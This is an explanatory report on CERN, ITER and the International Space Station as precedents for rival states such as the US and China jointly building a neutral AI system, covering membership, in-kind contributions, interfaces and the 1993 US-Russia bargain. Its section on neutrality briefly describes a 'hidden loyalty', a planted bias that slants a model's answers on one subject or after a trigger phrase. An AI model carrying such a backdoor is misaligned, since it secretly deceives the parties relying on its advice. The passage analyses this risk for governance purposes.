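# CERN, ITER and the International Space Station as precedents for an AI system built jointly by rival states

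## The three projects and the question they are asked to answer

The International Space Station (ISS), the ITER fusion reactor and the physics laboratory CERN are among the largest scientific projects that states have ever shared. The ISS orbits the Earth with a crew from several countries. ITER is being built in the south of France to try to get energy from fusion, the process that powers the sun. CERN, near Geneva, runs accelerators that smash particles together so that physicists can study what comes out. Governments that had reason to distrust one another shared the work on at least two of the three.

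Two rival states, say the United States and China, might want a single artificial intelligence (AI) system to help with their dealings. It could advise both on the likely effects of a sanction, monitor whether each keeps to a limit that both have signed, or mediate by proposing terms. Each state would find it hard to accept a system made by the other, because the maker could have built in a bias that the other could not find. Some people therefore suggest that the two build the system together, and they are interested in the record of the three projects for this reason.

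*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists a joint AI "megaproject" among twelve ways governments could steer AI by controlling computing hardware, though its nineteen authors differ widely on which of the twelve, if any, are desirable. Others have proposed a "CERN for AI", a label for various publicly funded multinational institutions that would build or study AI. Neither idea requires rival states to take part. In this report, a jointly built AI is a single system that two or more states, including at least two rivals, design, train and run together.

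### The machines and their members

The ISS is a laboratory of more than 400 tonnes that orbits about 250 miles up. Its legal basis is the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA) of 29 January 1998, the text of which is attached to Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999). Fifteen governments are parties: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states, which count together as one partner. *Structuring Future International Cooperation*, by Cline, Finarelli and colleagues, who worked on the programme from its start, explains that NASA, the American space agency, has a separate memorandum under the treaty with each of the four other partners' agencies. The first piece went up in late 1998, and crews have lived aboard since late 2000. *How much does it cost?*, an old European Space Agency page, gives €100 billion for development, assembly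 and ten years of running. The station has now run for some 26 years, so the full cost must be much higher. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the International Space Station* (2021) put the cost at about $3 billion a year.

The partners designed the station to last 15 years. Adnkronos' *Accordo tra ESA e Vast per il futuro delle stazioni spaziali commerciali* (2026) gives the current plan as retirement at the end of 2030 and a controlled fall into the Pacific early in 2031. That date could still change. In July 2026 the head of the Russian space agency announced that Russia and the United States had agreed to operate the station through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). By October a Russian deputy prime minister was describing talks about an extension to 2032, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *International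 Space Station operations may be extended until 2032*. NASA officials have told the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that the structure could hold until the late 2030s or about 2040 (GAO, 2026).

ITER is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped steel vessel in which magnets hold an extremely hot gas away from the walls so that atomic nuclei in it can fuse. It is meant to show that fusion is feasible as a source of energy, and will not supply a power grid. Its seven members are China, the European Union (through Euratom, its nuclear community), India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed its founding treaty in Paris on 21 November 2006, and the Official Journal of the European Union published it as the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). Europe, as host, bears 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the other six members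 9.1 percent each, according to ITER's published figures.

The total cost behind those percentages is harder to state, because members deliver nine-tenths of their share as finished parts, and the same part costs different sums in Korea and in Italy. ITER once estimated construction at about €13 billion, assuming that all the manufacturing took place in Europe. That estimate is old, and Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) reports that the latest delay alone adds about €5 billion.

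The ITER treaty may expire before the planned experiments are finished. It entered into force on 24 October 2007, according to the record of the same title kept by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, and it runs for 35 years, to October 2042. The last five years are for shutting the reactor down, unless France agrees to fewer. On the present schedule, given in 24 Kanal's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*, the first experiments start in 2034, but the reactor won't use the mix of deuterium and tritium that a power plant would burn until 2039. By default, shutdown would therefore begin about two years before the reactor had tried that fuel. The members can extend the treaty by at most ten years, and they must agree unanimously by October 2036. Even that may not be enough, because ITER plans twenty years of experiments. Starting in 2034, these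 would end in 2054, two years after the longest extension, so the seven members would have to shrink the programme or amend the treaty.

CERN is the oldest of the three and the least like a single machine. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, and it entered into force on 29 September 1954. CERN's *Our Member States* now lists 25 members, all of them European except Israel. They pay for the laboratory and its accelerators, chiefly the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). CERN puts their contributions for 2026 at about CHF 1.23 billion, of which the United Kingdom owes 15 percent. CERN covers only part of the cost of the experiments that use the accelerators. Funding agencies from member and non-member states finance, build and run these experiments with the more than 600 institutes that use the site. CERN has no retirement date, and when one accelerator has done its work, the members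 can decide to build another.

### How far each one joined rivals

Of the three projects, ITER has the membership most relevant to US-China relations, because the United States, China and Russia are all full members with equal shares. But ITER has not run yet, so its twenty years are evidence of how rivals build a machine together, with almost no evidence of how they behave once it works.

The ISS has run for a quarter of a century, and it ties its partners more tightly. Cline and colleagues describe a station on which each partner depends on the performance of all the others, and the partners' astronauts live on it. The United States and Russia are the only great rivals involved, since China is not a party to the agreement. The original agreement of 1988 joined the United States to its Cold War friends, and Russia received its invitation in December 1993, two years after the Soviet Union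 dissolved. The rivalry was at a low point when the two sides signed, and it later returned.

CERN is the weakest precedent of the three. France and West Germany signed its convention in 1953, only eight years after the war between France and Germany ended, but by then both were on the Western side of the Cold War, as were most of the other founders. The exception was Yugoslavia, which was communist but outside the Soviet bloc, and it left in 1961. No country from that bloc became a member until Poland did in 1991. Before then, the bloc's physicists had access to experiments through agreements between institutions, but their governments had no vote. The United States, China and Russia are still not members. The United States is an Observer for the LHC, and China has a co-operation agreement. An older CERN page lists Russia as an Observer, but the current list does not. CERN is therefore a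 looser kind of precedent, in which scientists from rival states work on one experiment at a laboratory that a group of friendly states owns.

### In-kind contributions, interfaces and export controls

All three projects involve in-kind contributions, in which a partner provides its share as finished parts or services instead of money. Each ITER member signs contracts with its own factories and laboratories and ships what they make to France. In *What is the European contribution to ITER?*, Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that manages Europe's share, describes the advantage as protection from changes in exchange rates. ITER also says the work prepares each member's industry to build the reactors that are supposed to follow, a reason that probably matters more to finance ministries.

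Parts made in different countries have to fit together at an interface, the agreed boundary (shape, power, data, forces) between one partner's part and another's. ITER's vacuum vessel, for example, consists of nine steel sectors, of which Korea made four and Europe five. The last one to arrive, in October 2026, weighs 440 tonnes. Workers fit each sector with heat shielding and two magnet coils of about 310 tonnes each, then lower the assembly into the reactor pit with millimetre precision. Later they will weld the nine sectors into a ring. In principle, a Korean manufacturer needs to know only the edge where its sector touches an Italian one, but in practice the European team also drew on what its Korean colleagues had learned, as 24 Kanal reports.

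Export controls partly determine how much the partners in a joint project may share. These national laws require a licence before sensitive goods or technical data go to foreigners, including treaty partners. Article 20 of the ITER Agreement leaves such laws fully in force, so no member has to hand over material, equipment or technology against its own rules. Export controls already apply to AI hardware. Sastry and colleagues note that governments restrict sales of computing equipment to competing countries, and China is the main target of the American restrictions.

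### What goes into an AI system

Current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is a very long series of simple arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers in those steps are the model's weights. A large model has many billions of weights, which developers set through a process called training rather than by hand. They start with weights that are close to random, feed the network text, and have it predict the next word. A program measures the error in each prediction and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, over text on the scale of a good part of the public internet, the network can write, translate and answer questions.

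Sastry and colleagues identify three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms (the code that defines the network and how it learns) and computing power, or "compute". Training uses more compute than any other stage of development. Developers then adjust the model further, for instance by having people rate its answers and using the ratings to change the weights again. A partner in a joint project could contribute or tamper at any of these points.

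The finished product of an AI project is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Sastry and colleagues build much of their argument on the contrast between chips, which are physical objects that can be kept out of someone's hands, and data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to lock up. This makes the older projects poor precedents on this point. Russia could not take a working ISS home if it left, but a partner that leaves an AI project with a copy of the weights has the whole system, and so does the partner that stays. Even with the file, an engineer can inspect every number and still be unable to predict how the model will answer a new question.

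### What "neutral" would have to mean

A system is neutral if neither side can secretly steer it, its answers favour neither side, and neither side can change it or switch it off alone. These conditions concern the system's origin, behaviour and control respectively, and a system can easily meet one and fail another.

Origin concerns who made the system and what they might have hidden in it. The danger is usually called a hidden loyalty, meaning a concealed tendency to serve one party that was built into the system during its development. Such a model might give fair advice for years but slant its answers on a single subject, or only after a particular phrase. Joint building is mainly a response to this fear, since engineers from both countries would be present. Their presence may not be enough, because a partner that supplied only a small part of the training data could try to plant a hidden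 loyalty there, and the other side would have to find it.

Even if nobody tampers with the system, its answers can still favour one state, because most of its training text was in English or because the people who rated its answers came mostly from one country. There is also no agreed neutral position against which to measure bias. An answer on the status of Taiwan that looks balanced in Washington may look like a provocation in Beijing. The three precedents offer the least guidance on the system's behaviour, because none of them has to answer questions about political disputes. CERN comes nearest because it produces findings, but its findings don't decide territorial claims. Neutrality also doesn't guarantee competence, since a coin toss favours neither side but can't reliably judge whether a radar signal was a missile.

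Control concerns who can alter the weights or cut the power once the system is finished, and whether one government can do so without the other. Cline and colleagues describe how the United States and Russia share the operations that keep the whole ISS running, such as mission control. Control of ITER is more lopsided. It stands in France and is subject to French law on nuclear safety and licensing. Under the agreement in the Official Journal of the European Union, the members cannot decide those matters without the European side's consent. The computers that run a jointly built AI would also have to be in some country, and that country's government could send police into the building.

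## Why rivals agreed to build together, and who was kept out

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and for two days three astronauts and two cosmonauts visited one another in orbit. President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had signed the agreement for the flight in May 1972 as part of détente, a thaw in the Cold War. Critics complained that the flight wasted scarce money on a gesture, according to *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Nixon and Ford administrations hoped it would lead to more cooperation. In May 1977 NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to study flights of the Space Shuttle to a Soviet Salyut station, and possibly a later international platform, according to Logsdon and Millar's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (2001).

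The plan ended because of politics, not a fault in the spacecraft. American interest waned in 1978 because of Soviet human rights abuses, and President Carter sharply cut the remaining work after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In 1982 the Reagan administration let the underlying space agreement lapse in retaliation for martial law in Poland. The two governments signed a new one in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, but its sixteen areas of cooperation did not include human spaceflight.

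### The invitation to Russia and the rocket engines for India

The space station began between those two agreements, when relations with the Soviet Union were tense. In January 1984 President Reagan invited America's friends and allies to help build it, and Cline and colleagues write that nobody seriously considered the Soviet Union as a partner, whatever its abilities. The station was supposed to demonstrate American leadership and the solidarity of the alliance, and a Soviet module would have undermined that message. The allies had their own reasons to accept. Canada expected work for its aerospace firms, Europe wanted some independence in human spaceflight, and Japan felt that it had missed out on the Shuttle.

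A few days before Reagan's speech, American officials privately offered Moscow a smaller project, a mock rescue in which the Shuttle would fly to a Salyut station. The Soviet government responded coolly, and for the next two years it insisted on progress in space arms control before it would consider more cooperation, so both sides were reluctant.

By 1993 the Soviet Union had dissolved, and the American and Russian space programmes were both in trouble. Several of President Clinton's advisers, including his budget director, wanted him to cancel the planned US space station. He ordered a cheaper design instead, and in June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to keep the project. In Russia, state orders to the space industry had collapsed. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the industry had lost 30 to 35 percent of its workers in three years, and reported that in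 1994 the Russian Space Agency got about a quarter of the money it had asked for. Russia was planning a new station, Mir 2, but had few resources to build it. In March 1993 the head of the agency and the head of Energia, the country's main builder of crewed spacecraft, wrote to NASA that merging the two station projects could save "billions of dollars".

The White House had political reasons to listen. Clinton was about to meet the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and wanted a dramatic way to show support for him while opponents in parliament were trying to remove him. Clinton's officials also worried that unpaid Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills abroad. By one account, Russian authorities had stopped more than 50 rocket scientists at a Moscow airport in December 1992 on their way to jobs in North Korea. A shared station would give such engineers civilian work at home and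 give their employers something to lose. The idea still had opponents in Washington, and a team of Russian engineers who had come to advise on the new design went home in early May, frustrated by the delays.

The largest obstacle was a contract with India. In 1992 a Russian trading company, Glavkosmos, had agreed to sell the Indian space agency rocket engines that burn extremely cold liquefied fuel, together with the technology to make more of them. The United States said that the sale violated the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among Western industrial countries to withhold missiles able to carry 500 kilograms more than 300 kilometres, and imposed trade sanctions on both the company and the agency. Russia, which was not a member, replied that such engines could not easily be turned into weapons. This argument had some merit, since the engines take a long time to prepare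 for launch and a missile has to be ready at once. But the Office of Technology Assessment judged that some of the manufacturing technology would still have been useful to a missile programme.

Yeltsin reportedly offered to cancel the contract if the United States made up the lost income. The Americans replied that a role in the station and access to the market for launching commercial satellites were enough compensation. That access was valuable because most communications satellites were American or had American parts, so a Russian rocket could not carry them without an American export licence. The talks stalled, the Russian prime minister postponed a visit to Washington, and the United States threatened to extend its sanctions to more Russian organisations. On 15 July 1993 Russia gave way and agreed to deliver the engines without the technology and to follow the missile rules from then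 on. The next day, Logsdon and Millar note, NASA and the Russian agency signed an agreement to study a larger Russian role in the station.

The US and Russian governments signed documents in Washington on 2 September covering missile exports, commercial launches and human spaceflight. Russia could launch eight large commercial payloads by 2000, at prices no more than 7.5 percent below the lowest bid from a market economy. It would also receive $400 million over four years for its services. Other purchases brought the American payments to nearly $650 million, by far the largest transfer of US public money to Russia in that period. NASA had almost always avoided paying its partners because it believed that partners who found their own money were more committed.

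The Americans expected a better station in return. According to the plan of November 1993, the partners would finish the redesigned station 15 months sooner with Russia than without it. The station would hold a crew of six instead of four, and a second fleet of rockets could reach it if the Shuttle was grounded. Russia's part was large enough that a Russian delay would delay the whole station.

Canada, Europe and Japan learned of all this as it happened, but Washington did not formally ask for their consent until October. The Office of Technology Assessment describes them as angry. They still invited Russia on 6 December, and Russia accepted ten days later. They probably felt they had little choice, because their budgets were strained by then and they had already put years of work into the station.

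A year after the station survived in the House by one vote, the House approved it by a margin of more than a hundred. Logsdon and Millar treat this as proof that the partnership won over Congress. It may well have, but the station had also become cheaper by then, and nobody knows how many votes the lower cost changed.

### What the bargain bought

The Office of Technology Assessment studied the deal with Russia in 1995, before any part of the station had flown, and concluded that the United States would benefit at least as much in foreign policy as in space. Politics had broken up earlier joint projects and was now driving new ones. The office warned that a sharp decline in relations between the two countries could slow the station or even end it, although it thought the station's prominence might protect it from passing quarrels. It also reported the objection that American money was propping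 up the industry that had built the Soviet missile force. It answered that most of the money, perhaps all of it, would go to the parts of the industry that worked on spaceflight.

By the time of the second assessment, the partnership had a record to examine. NASA paid George Washington University to study what the partnership had done for American policy, not for the station, and gave the editors, Logsdon and Millar, full independence. They collected papers from ten specialists in Russian affairs and security policy and held a one-day workshop in December 2000, promising not to attribute remarks by name.

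Nearly all the specialists thought the effect on the Russian space industry had been large. Civilians had taken over a sector the military used to run. The Russian agency had set up an export control department, and most of the exporters among its 104 facilities had staff trained in the rules. Hardly any of the station's known major Russian contractors had been publicly implicated in a serious violation. The view inside the US government at the time was that the nuclear power industry had made many more unwelcome transfers to countries such as Iran.

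This evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies with American contracts had less need of Iranian ones, so the comparison partly reflects which companies were short of money. A company that nobody has publicly accused may not have been caught. The editors admit that no one had seriously tried to measure the effects directly. One sceptic at the workshop called the station's contribution to arms control hardly significant, because the station employed only a small part of the Russian rocket industry and the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old.

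Specialists outside the space industry thought the station had done much less for relations between the United States and Russia. By 2000 the two governments had fallen out over the expansion of NATO, the bombing of Yugoslavia and American missile defence, and the station had prevented none of these disputes. "When the going gets tough, the influence of particular programs will be minimal," one specialist said. In this view, a joint project has to be worth doing for its own sake.

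The bargain would be hard to repeat with China over AI. In 1993 Russia needed money and export licences, and the United States could supply both. China is not short of money, and its AI companies do not depend on American contracts to survive. The closest equivalent to the old licences is access to advanced chips, which the United States restricts and Chinese developers want. A deal to build an AI system together might therefore depend on a side agreement about chips. The United States would find that awkward to offer because chips, unlike satellite launches, would directly strengthen China's own AI projects.

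### Fusion and the Serpukhov accelerator

ITER goes back to November 1985, when Reagan and Gorbachev first met, in Geneva, and jointly called for wider cooperation on fusion. Relations were still poor. The US-Soviet agreement on space cooperation had lapsed three years earlier and would not be replaced for more than a year. Fusion was a convenient subject because the tokamak was a Soviet invention, the two countries' scientists had been comparing results since the late 1950s, and a power plant was decades off, so neither side had to give up much of military or commercial value. Each could also expect to pay for only part of a machine too expensive to build alone. Design work began in 1988, with Europe and Japan as the other two partners.

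The United States left ITER in the late 1990s because Congress thought the reactor cost too much and doubted that it would perform as promised. Rivalry had little to do with it, since Russia was by then also a partner in the space station. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and produced a smaller design at roughly half the price. In early 2003 the United States announced that it would return, and at about the same time China joined the negotiations, bringing another share of the construction cost. China most likely wanted the experience, for its industry and its own fusion programme, and a seat equal to those of the older powers, which the 2006 treaty gave it.

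CERN's agreement with the Soviet Union was narrower and came at a less friendly time. In 1967 the Soviet Union was finishing an accelerator near Serpukhov, south of Moscow, that would reach 70 billion electronvolts, more than twice the energy of CERN's largest machine. CERN's physicists wanted to use it, and the Soviet laboratory needed equipment to extract the beam and sort the particles, which CERN knew how to build. Under the agreement, signed that July, CERN supplied the equipment and its physicists got time on the accelerator for joint experiments.

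The two sides owned nothing jointly, and either could have stopped with a fairly small loss. This probably made the agreement easier to sign in the middle of the Cold War. It also makes the case less useful as a precedent for a jointly built AI, where the two sides would have to produce one system and depend on it afterwards. The case would be a closer parallel to an exchange in which one country lends computing time and the other supplies software for testing models.

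### China and the space station

Chinese officials said in the 2000s that they would like to join the ISS. In 2011 Congress made this much harder by passing the Wolf Amendment. Representative Frank Wolf, who wrote it, objected to China's record on espionage and human rights. The amendment, part of a spending law and renewed in later ones, bars NASA from spending its money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress specifically allows it. Later versions allow exceptions if officials certify that no sensitive technology will pass to China.

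The amendment does not mention the ISS or rule out multilateral projects. But China would need its own memorandum with NASA, as the other partners have, and the amendment prohibits that kind of arrangement. ITER's members instead work through one international organisation, and the American share comes from the Department of Energy, which the amendment does not cover. This helps explain why the United States could share a fusion reactor with China but refuse to share a space station. The technology also mattered, because rockets and spacecraft have military uses that a tokamak lacks.

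China built its own station, Tiangong, and completed its basic three-module structure in 2022. The exclusion may have slowed the Chinese programme, but it did not stop it. Keeping a country out of a project does little to keep it from the technology if one of the members is willing to sell, and some of China's know-how had come from Russia, which by 2000 was a full partner in the ISS. At the workshop that year, one specialist described Shenzhou, the spacecraft that China was developing to carry its crews, as clearly an upgrade of the Russian Soyuz, and worried about what else was passing from Russia to China unnoticed.

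India was also shut out of engine technology it had a contract for, against its government's wishes, as one of the concessions in an agreement between two larger powers.

### Whether cooperation can improve relations

The American and Soviet record in space fits the view that cooperation follows better relations rather than creating them. The joint flight grew out of détente, and work on a sequel ended when détente did. The two countries signed a new agreement only after Gorbachev came to power, and Russia received its invitation only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. On this evidence, a proposal for the United States and China to build an AI system together would have to wait until relations improved for other reasons.

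Governments have some say in whether a quarrel ends a joint project, as France's dealings with the Soviet Union show. President de Gaulle began space cooperation with Moscow in 1966, mainly to show his independence from Washington. In 1982, the year the American agreement with Moscow lapsed, France started a series of joint human flights with the Soviet Union. France also disapproved of events in Poland, but it adjusted the scale of the work and kept the ties. Even the Americans made exceptions, notably for a joint satellite system that locates people in distress. Projects seem easier to spare when they have a use beyond symbolism and attract less attention.

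Still, cooperation can continue through bad relations without improving them. The argument that it does improve them rests on the relationships between the people who work together. Laurini, in *International Partnerships for Space Exploration*, draws on thirty years in NASA's human spaceflight programmes. Before the station went up, astronauts flew on Russia's Mir, cosmonauts flew on the Shuttle, and the Shuttle docked with Mir. Laurini concedes that the benefits of any one mission may not have justified its cost. But together the missions put engineers and managers in Russia for long periods, where many learned the language and how their counterparts made decisions. She credits the missions with building the trust that the later work relied on. This is a NASA insider's account, and the trust it describes was between colleagues who already had orders to work together.

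Several of the specialists whom Logsdon and Millar consulted also argued that the contracts were creating a group inside Russia with a lasting interest in good relations, because its wages and standing abroad depended on the contracts. The two governments set up a special channel on missile exports between the American national security adviser and the head of the Russian Space Agency, which suggests that such people could have some influence. The cancelled technology transfer to India is the clearest case of changed behaviour, but Russia agreed to the cancellation before the partnership existed, under threat of sanctions and with the promise of money and markets. One specialist who thought well of the new friendships said that expecting them to change Russian policy in a crisis "seems to be asking much".

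## How the work was divided

Countries that build a machine together have to divide it into work packages, each a part that one partner designs, makes and delivers. How they divide it determines how much each partner depends on the others and how much it learns. The ISS partners mostly built whole modules and joined them in orbit. At ITER, several members often make the same component so that each member's industry learns how to make it. CERN builds its accelerators itself, largely with its members' cash, and leaves the detectors to groups of outside institutes.

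### A joint between two spacecraft

The main shared part on the Apollo-Soyuz flight of 1975 was the docking mechanism. In both countries' existing docking gear, a probe on the active craft slid into a cone on the passive one. When the two countries' engineers met in Moscow in October 1970, the Americans proposed fitting an Apollo-type cone into the Soviet craft. Jenks (2021) writes in *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace* that the Soviet engineers had no intention of taking the passive role.

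Caldwell Johnson of NASA then described a mechanism without fixed roles, which he called "androgynous". The Soviet translator apparently did not know the word and wrote down something closer to "endogenous". But Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the lead Soviet docking engineer, knew the idea, having spent about two years on a similar design for Soviet craft. Jenks treats the mechanism as an attempt to engineer parity between the superpowers. Pride mattered, but NASA also had a practical complaint about the old design. Its probe and cone sat in the passage the crew had to crawl through, and if they jammed there, the docking was useless.

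In the new design, each craft carried a ring with guides around its edge, and either craft could take the active role in a docking while the other's ring stayed still. The active craft pushed its ring forward, the guides of the two rings slid between each other, and latches caught. Shock absorbers behind the active ring took up the impact, a winch pulled the ring back in, and hooks locked the craft together around a sealed tunnel. The crews swapped roles when they docked a second time during the flight.

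The engineers had to decide which features of the two halves needed to match. *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the flight, describes how each side brought a design to a meeting in Moscow in late 1971. The American design had four guides and hydraulic shock absorbers, and the Soviet one had three guides and electromechanical absorbers. The Americans wanted many absorbers because hydraulic ones were most likely to fail by leaking and collapsing. The Soviet engineers wanted few because electromechanical ones were most likely to jam.

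The docking guides had to mesh, and the two sides settled on three. They started from the Soviet design because the Soviet side had already invested in hardware for it and NASA had not. The capture latches followed the American design, while the ring and the locking hooks followed the Soviet one. The shock absorbers did not have to match, so each side could build any kind that absorbed the force of the docking. The Space Review notes that the two teams built distinctly different hardware to a common standard.

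Johnson considered dividing even this small mechanism between the countries, with each designing some of the parts that touched. He rejected the idea because agreeing on who designed what would probably take as long as the design itself. Instead, he asked for frequent meetings between the key designers, who would have the authority to settle technical questions on the spot. So even a simple boundary took a great deal of contact to produce, and the contact had to continue. According to *The Partnership*, NASA realised late in the project that pins and sockets on the two halves could bind, and that the strain could break a cable and leave the American gear useless in either role. NASA's contractor made new pins and sockets while the engineers discussed the problem with Moscow.

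Equal roles required a more complex docking mechanism, and Syromyatnikov writes in *Docking System of Androgynous and Peripheral Type* that this complexity raised a number of technical problems. A descendant of that mechanism now connects the American and Russian segments of the ISS. The 1975 version required much less of the two countries, because it joined two complete spacecraft, either of which could leave and fly home without the other.

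### How Russia became indispensable to the station

In the 1980s NASA planned a station that would work without its allies' contributions. Canada, Europe and Japan would add laboratories and equipment, but NASA kept them off the critical path, the chain of deliveries in which any delay holds up the whole project. It later made an exception for Canada's robotic arm, which the crews needed to assemble the station. Cline and colleagues write that when Russia joined, Congress tried many times, without success, to keep it off the critical path too.

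Russia built some of the station's early modules, mostly because of money. It could offer modules that it had already partly built, using designs that had flown before. Stockman, Boyle and Bacon (2010), in *International Space Station Systems Engineering Case Study*, explain that these modules appeared to carry less risk of delay and extra cost than new American ones. The plan was therefore to start assembly with the Russian-built module Zarya, and the first permanent crew had to wait for another, Zvezda.

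The United States paid for and owned the Zarya module. NASA's main contractor, Boeing, hired the Khrunichev factory in Moscow to build it. Work began in December 1994, and a Russian rocket launched the 19-tonne module in November 1998. Two weeks later a Shuttle crew attached Unity, an American connecting module that relied on Zarya for electricity and steering. The contract let Boeing survey the factory and watch the tests there, so the Americans could see some of the work, according to GAO's *Space Station* (1999).

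Zvezda held the living quarters, life support and main engines, and Russia had promised to build it with its own money. It was originally the core of Mir 2, a station Russia could no longer afford. In late 1995 NASA began to worry that the Russian government was not funding the work. Delivery slipped by eight months, then slipped further. By November 1997, according to GAO's *Space Station* (1997), the delay had cost NASA at least several hundred million dollars.

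NASA responded by building American substitutes and paying Russia at the same time. One substitute was the Interim Control Module, which could stand in for Zvezda's engines if Zvezda came late. Together with changes to Zarya, it would cost about $261 million. NASA also had to plan in case Russia supplied too few Progress cargo ships, which push the station back up as it loses height. It therefore wanted its own permanent propulsion module, at about $540 million, as well as cargo carriers and changes to the Shuttle, at another $190 million. According to SpaceNews, NASA considered using existing Russian hardware for this propulsion in 1997, even though the aim was to protect against Russian delays.

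The payments to Russia were smaller. NASA gave the Russian Space Agency $60 million in 1998 to keep the work going, and received 4,000 hours of Russian crew time for American research, along with some storage space. It planned to pay another $100 million in 1999. GAO reported that NASA expected to spend about $1.2 billion in all to guard against Russian failure. NASA took $110 million of this from the station's research budget and intended to put the money back later.

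Zvezda finally launched on 12 July 2000, nearly twenty months after Zarya. NASA stopped work on the Interim Control Module that October and cancelled the propulsion module in March 2001, when money was short and the risk seemed lower, as SpaceRef reports. Neither module flew, but that does not make them a mistake, because they were insurance. Cancelling the propulsion module did, however, leave NASA without the permanent replacement for Russian propulsion that it had wanted. Russia was also not the only source of the station's rising cost, since Boeing expected in 1999 to overrun its own contract by $986 million.

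Russia's place on the critical path gave it bargaining power. Cline and colleagues write that the Russians could "drive a hard bargain and secure a senior seat at the table". Russia had agreed to pay for Zvezda, but NASA could not let the work stop, so it covered some of the cost with the $60 million payment. NASA also had some power, because Russia needed the money. In February 1999 NASA's head told Congress that further payments would depend on progress with Zvezda, on Russia's other hardware, and on the future of the ageing Mir station. NASA doubted that Russia could support both stations at once. Russia brought Mir down two years later.

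NASA's *International Space Station Lessons Learned for Space Exploration* (2014) quotes a former employee who thought one of the programme's biggest mistakes was treating the Russians as a contractor while expecting them to act as a partner. A contractor can lose interest once it has delivered its part and been paid. To avoid this, the ISS agreements require each partner to maintain the hardware it supplied and bear a share of the common running costs.

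### What crossed the boundary between modules

Partners who build finished modules bring their own engineering standards. The ISS partners had agreed on a target of an 81 percent chance that no debris would pierce the station in its first ten years. NASA calculated this by multiplying 0.9 for the American segment by 0.9 for the Russian one, so a weakness in either would lower the figure for the whole station. The Russian module Zvezda fell short because its designers had worked before the station's requirements existed, and adding the missing shields would have made it too heavy to launch. Under the plan of 1999, it would fly for about three and a half years before astronauts could fit the shields in orbit. NASA put the risk of a puncture in that time at less than 10 percent and decided to grant a waiver.

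The Russian modules fell short in other ways. Much of the equipment in Zvezda needed air for cooling and would eventually fail if the cabin lost pressure. Its windows had two layers, while the American design had four. Noise in the Russian modules reached 65 to 75 decibels, against a limit of 55, and some cosmonauts had returned from Mir with permanent hearing loss. The Russian engineers replied that years of experience on Mir had shown their designs to be robust. They had a point, but the ISS was to have about eight times the surface area of Mir, so debris was more likely to hit it.

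Stockman and colleagues quote a senior engineer's advice to "make interfaces as simple as possible, then simplify further". He thought anything more than a structural connection was too complicated to run across a national border. The connections on the ISS go well beyond that. American gyroscopes hold the station at the right angle, and Russian thrusters help when the gyroscopes reach their limit. The Russian segment draws much of its electricity from the large American solar arrays, partly because Russia cancelled a solar tower of its own. Zvezda and the Progress ships have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, although American cargo ships can now provide some of it.

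These links could fail even when all the hardware worked. Stockman and colleagues describe how Russian controllers once sent commands to fire the thrusters before American controllers had disengaged the gyroscopes. In 2002, a NASA safety panel listed this among several incidents it blamed on miscommunication between the two countries' engineers. NASA had underestimated the language problem. Lengyel's *Capturing and Transferring Lessons Learned for Risk Reduction* reports that staff from the Shuttle flights to Mir warned that the ISS would probably have to run in both Russian and English. The station's managers resisted this and later had to pay for interpreters, language lessons and bilingual procedures.

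Testing was also hard, because many of the modules would be connected for the first time in orbit. The partners had to add them one at a time, and after each addition the incomplete station had to work as a spacecraft, with its own software and operating procedures. NASA eventually connected groups of modules on the ground and tested them together. According to its 2014 report, these tests found several faults that would have been difficult or impossible to fix in space.

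### Advice against relying on a single partner

As construction of the space station neared its end, the five partner agencies wrote down what they would do differently. The ISS Multilateral Coordination Board's *International Space Station Lessons Learned as Applied to Exploration* (2009) advises future projects not to put a single partner's contribution on the critical path. It recommends that at least two partners be able to perform each key function, and that every critical element have a backup of a different design, so one flaw cannot disable both. Both NASA and the Russian agency signed this advice, so it was not only an American complaint about Russian delays.

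The board advised against single sources "whenever financially practical". It also recommended that, where possible, one agency build each system from end to end, to reduce the number of interfaces between partners. The partners can follow both recommendations only if they pay for whole systems twice, which the board accepted they could not always afford.

The station's later history supports the case for backups, though not the fear of Russia that had led Congress to ask for them. After the Shuttle *Columbia* broke up in February 2003, NASA grounded the fleet for more than two years, and only Russian Soyuz craft could exchange crews. Without Russia's craft as a backup, the partners would probably have had to leave the station empty. From the Shuttle's retirement in 2011 until the first crewed flight of an American replacement in 2020, the station again depended on Soyuz alone, despite the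 board's warning against having only one source of crew transport.

The advice to have two sources for every critical part is harder to follow with two partners than with five. If the United States and China followed it in building an AI system together, each would have to be able to make all the critical parts. Each could then build a comparable system alone, and their only remaining reason to build one together would be to have a system they could both trust.

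### The same component from several factories

ITER's members shared the work on many of the important components, because a member that made only the vacuum vessel or only the magnets would have prepared its industry for just part of a future power plant. Europe made ten of the D-shaped magnet coils that surround the vessel, and Japan made nine, including a spare. Japan also made the steel cases for all of them. Six of the seven members produced superconducting cable for these coils, and a laboratory in Switzerland tested samples from every supplier to make sure they performed alike.

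Making one component in two places also provides a fallback. Europe was originally going to build seven of the nine vessel sectors and Korea two. When the European work fell behind, ITER moved two sectors to Korea in 2016, leaving Europe with five and Korea with four. ITER had no fallback for the thermal shield, a set of silver-coated panels that keep heat away from the magnets, because Korea supplied all of the panels.

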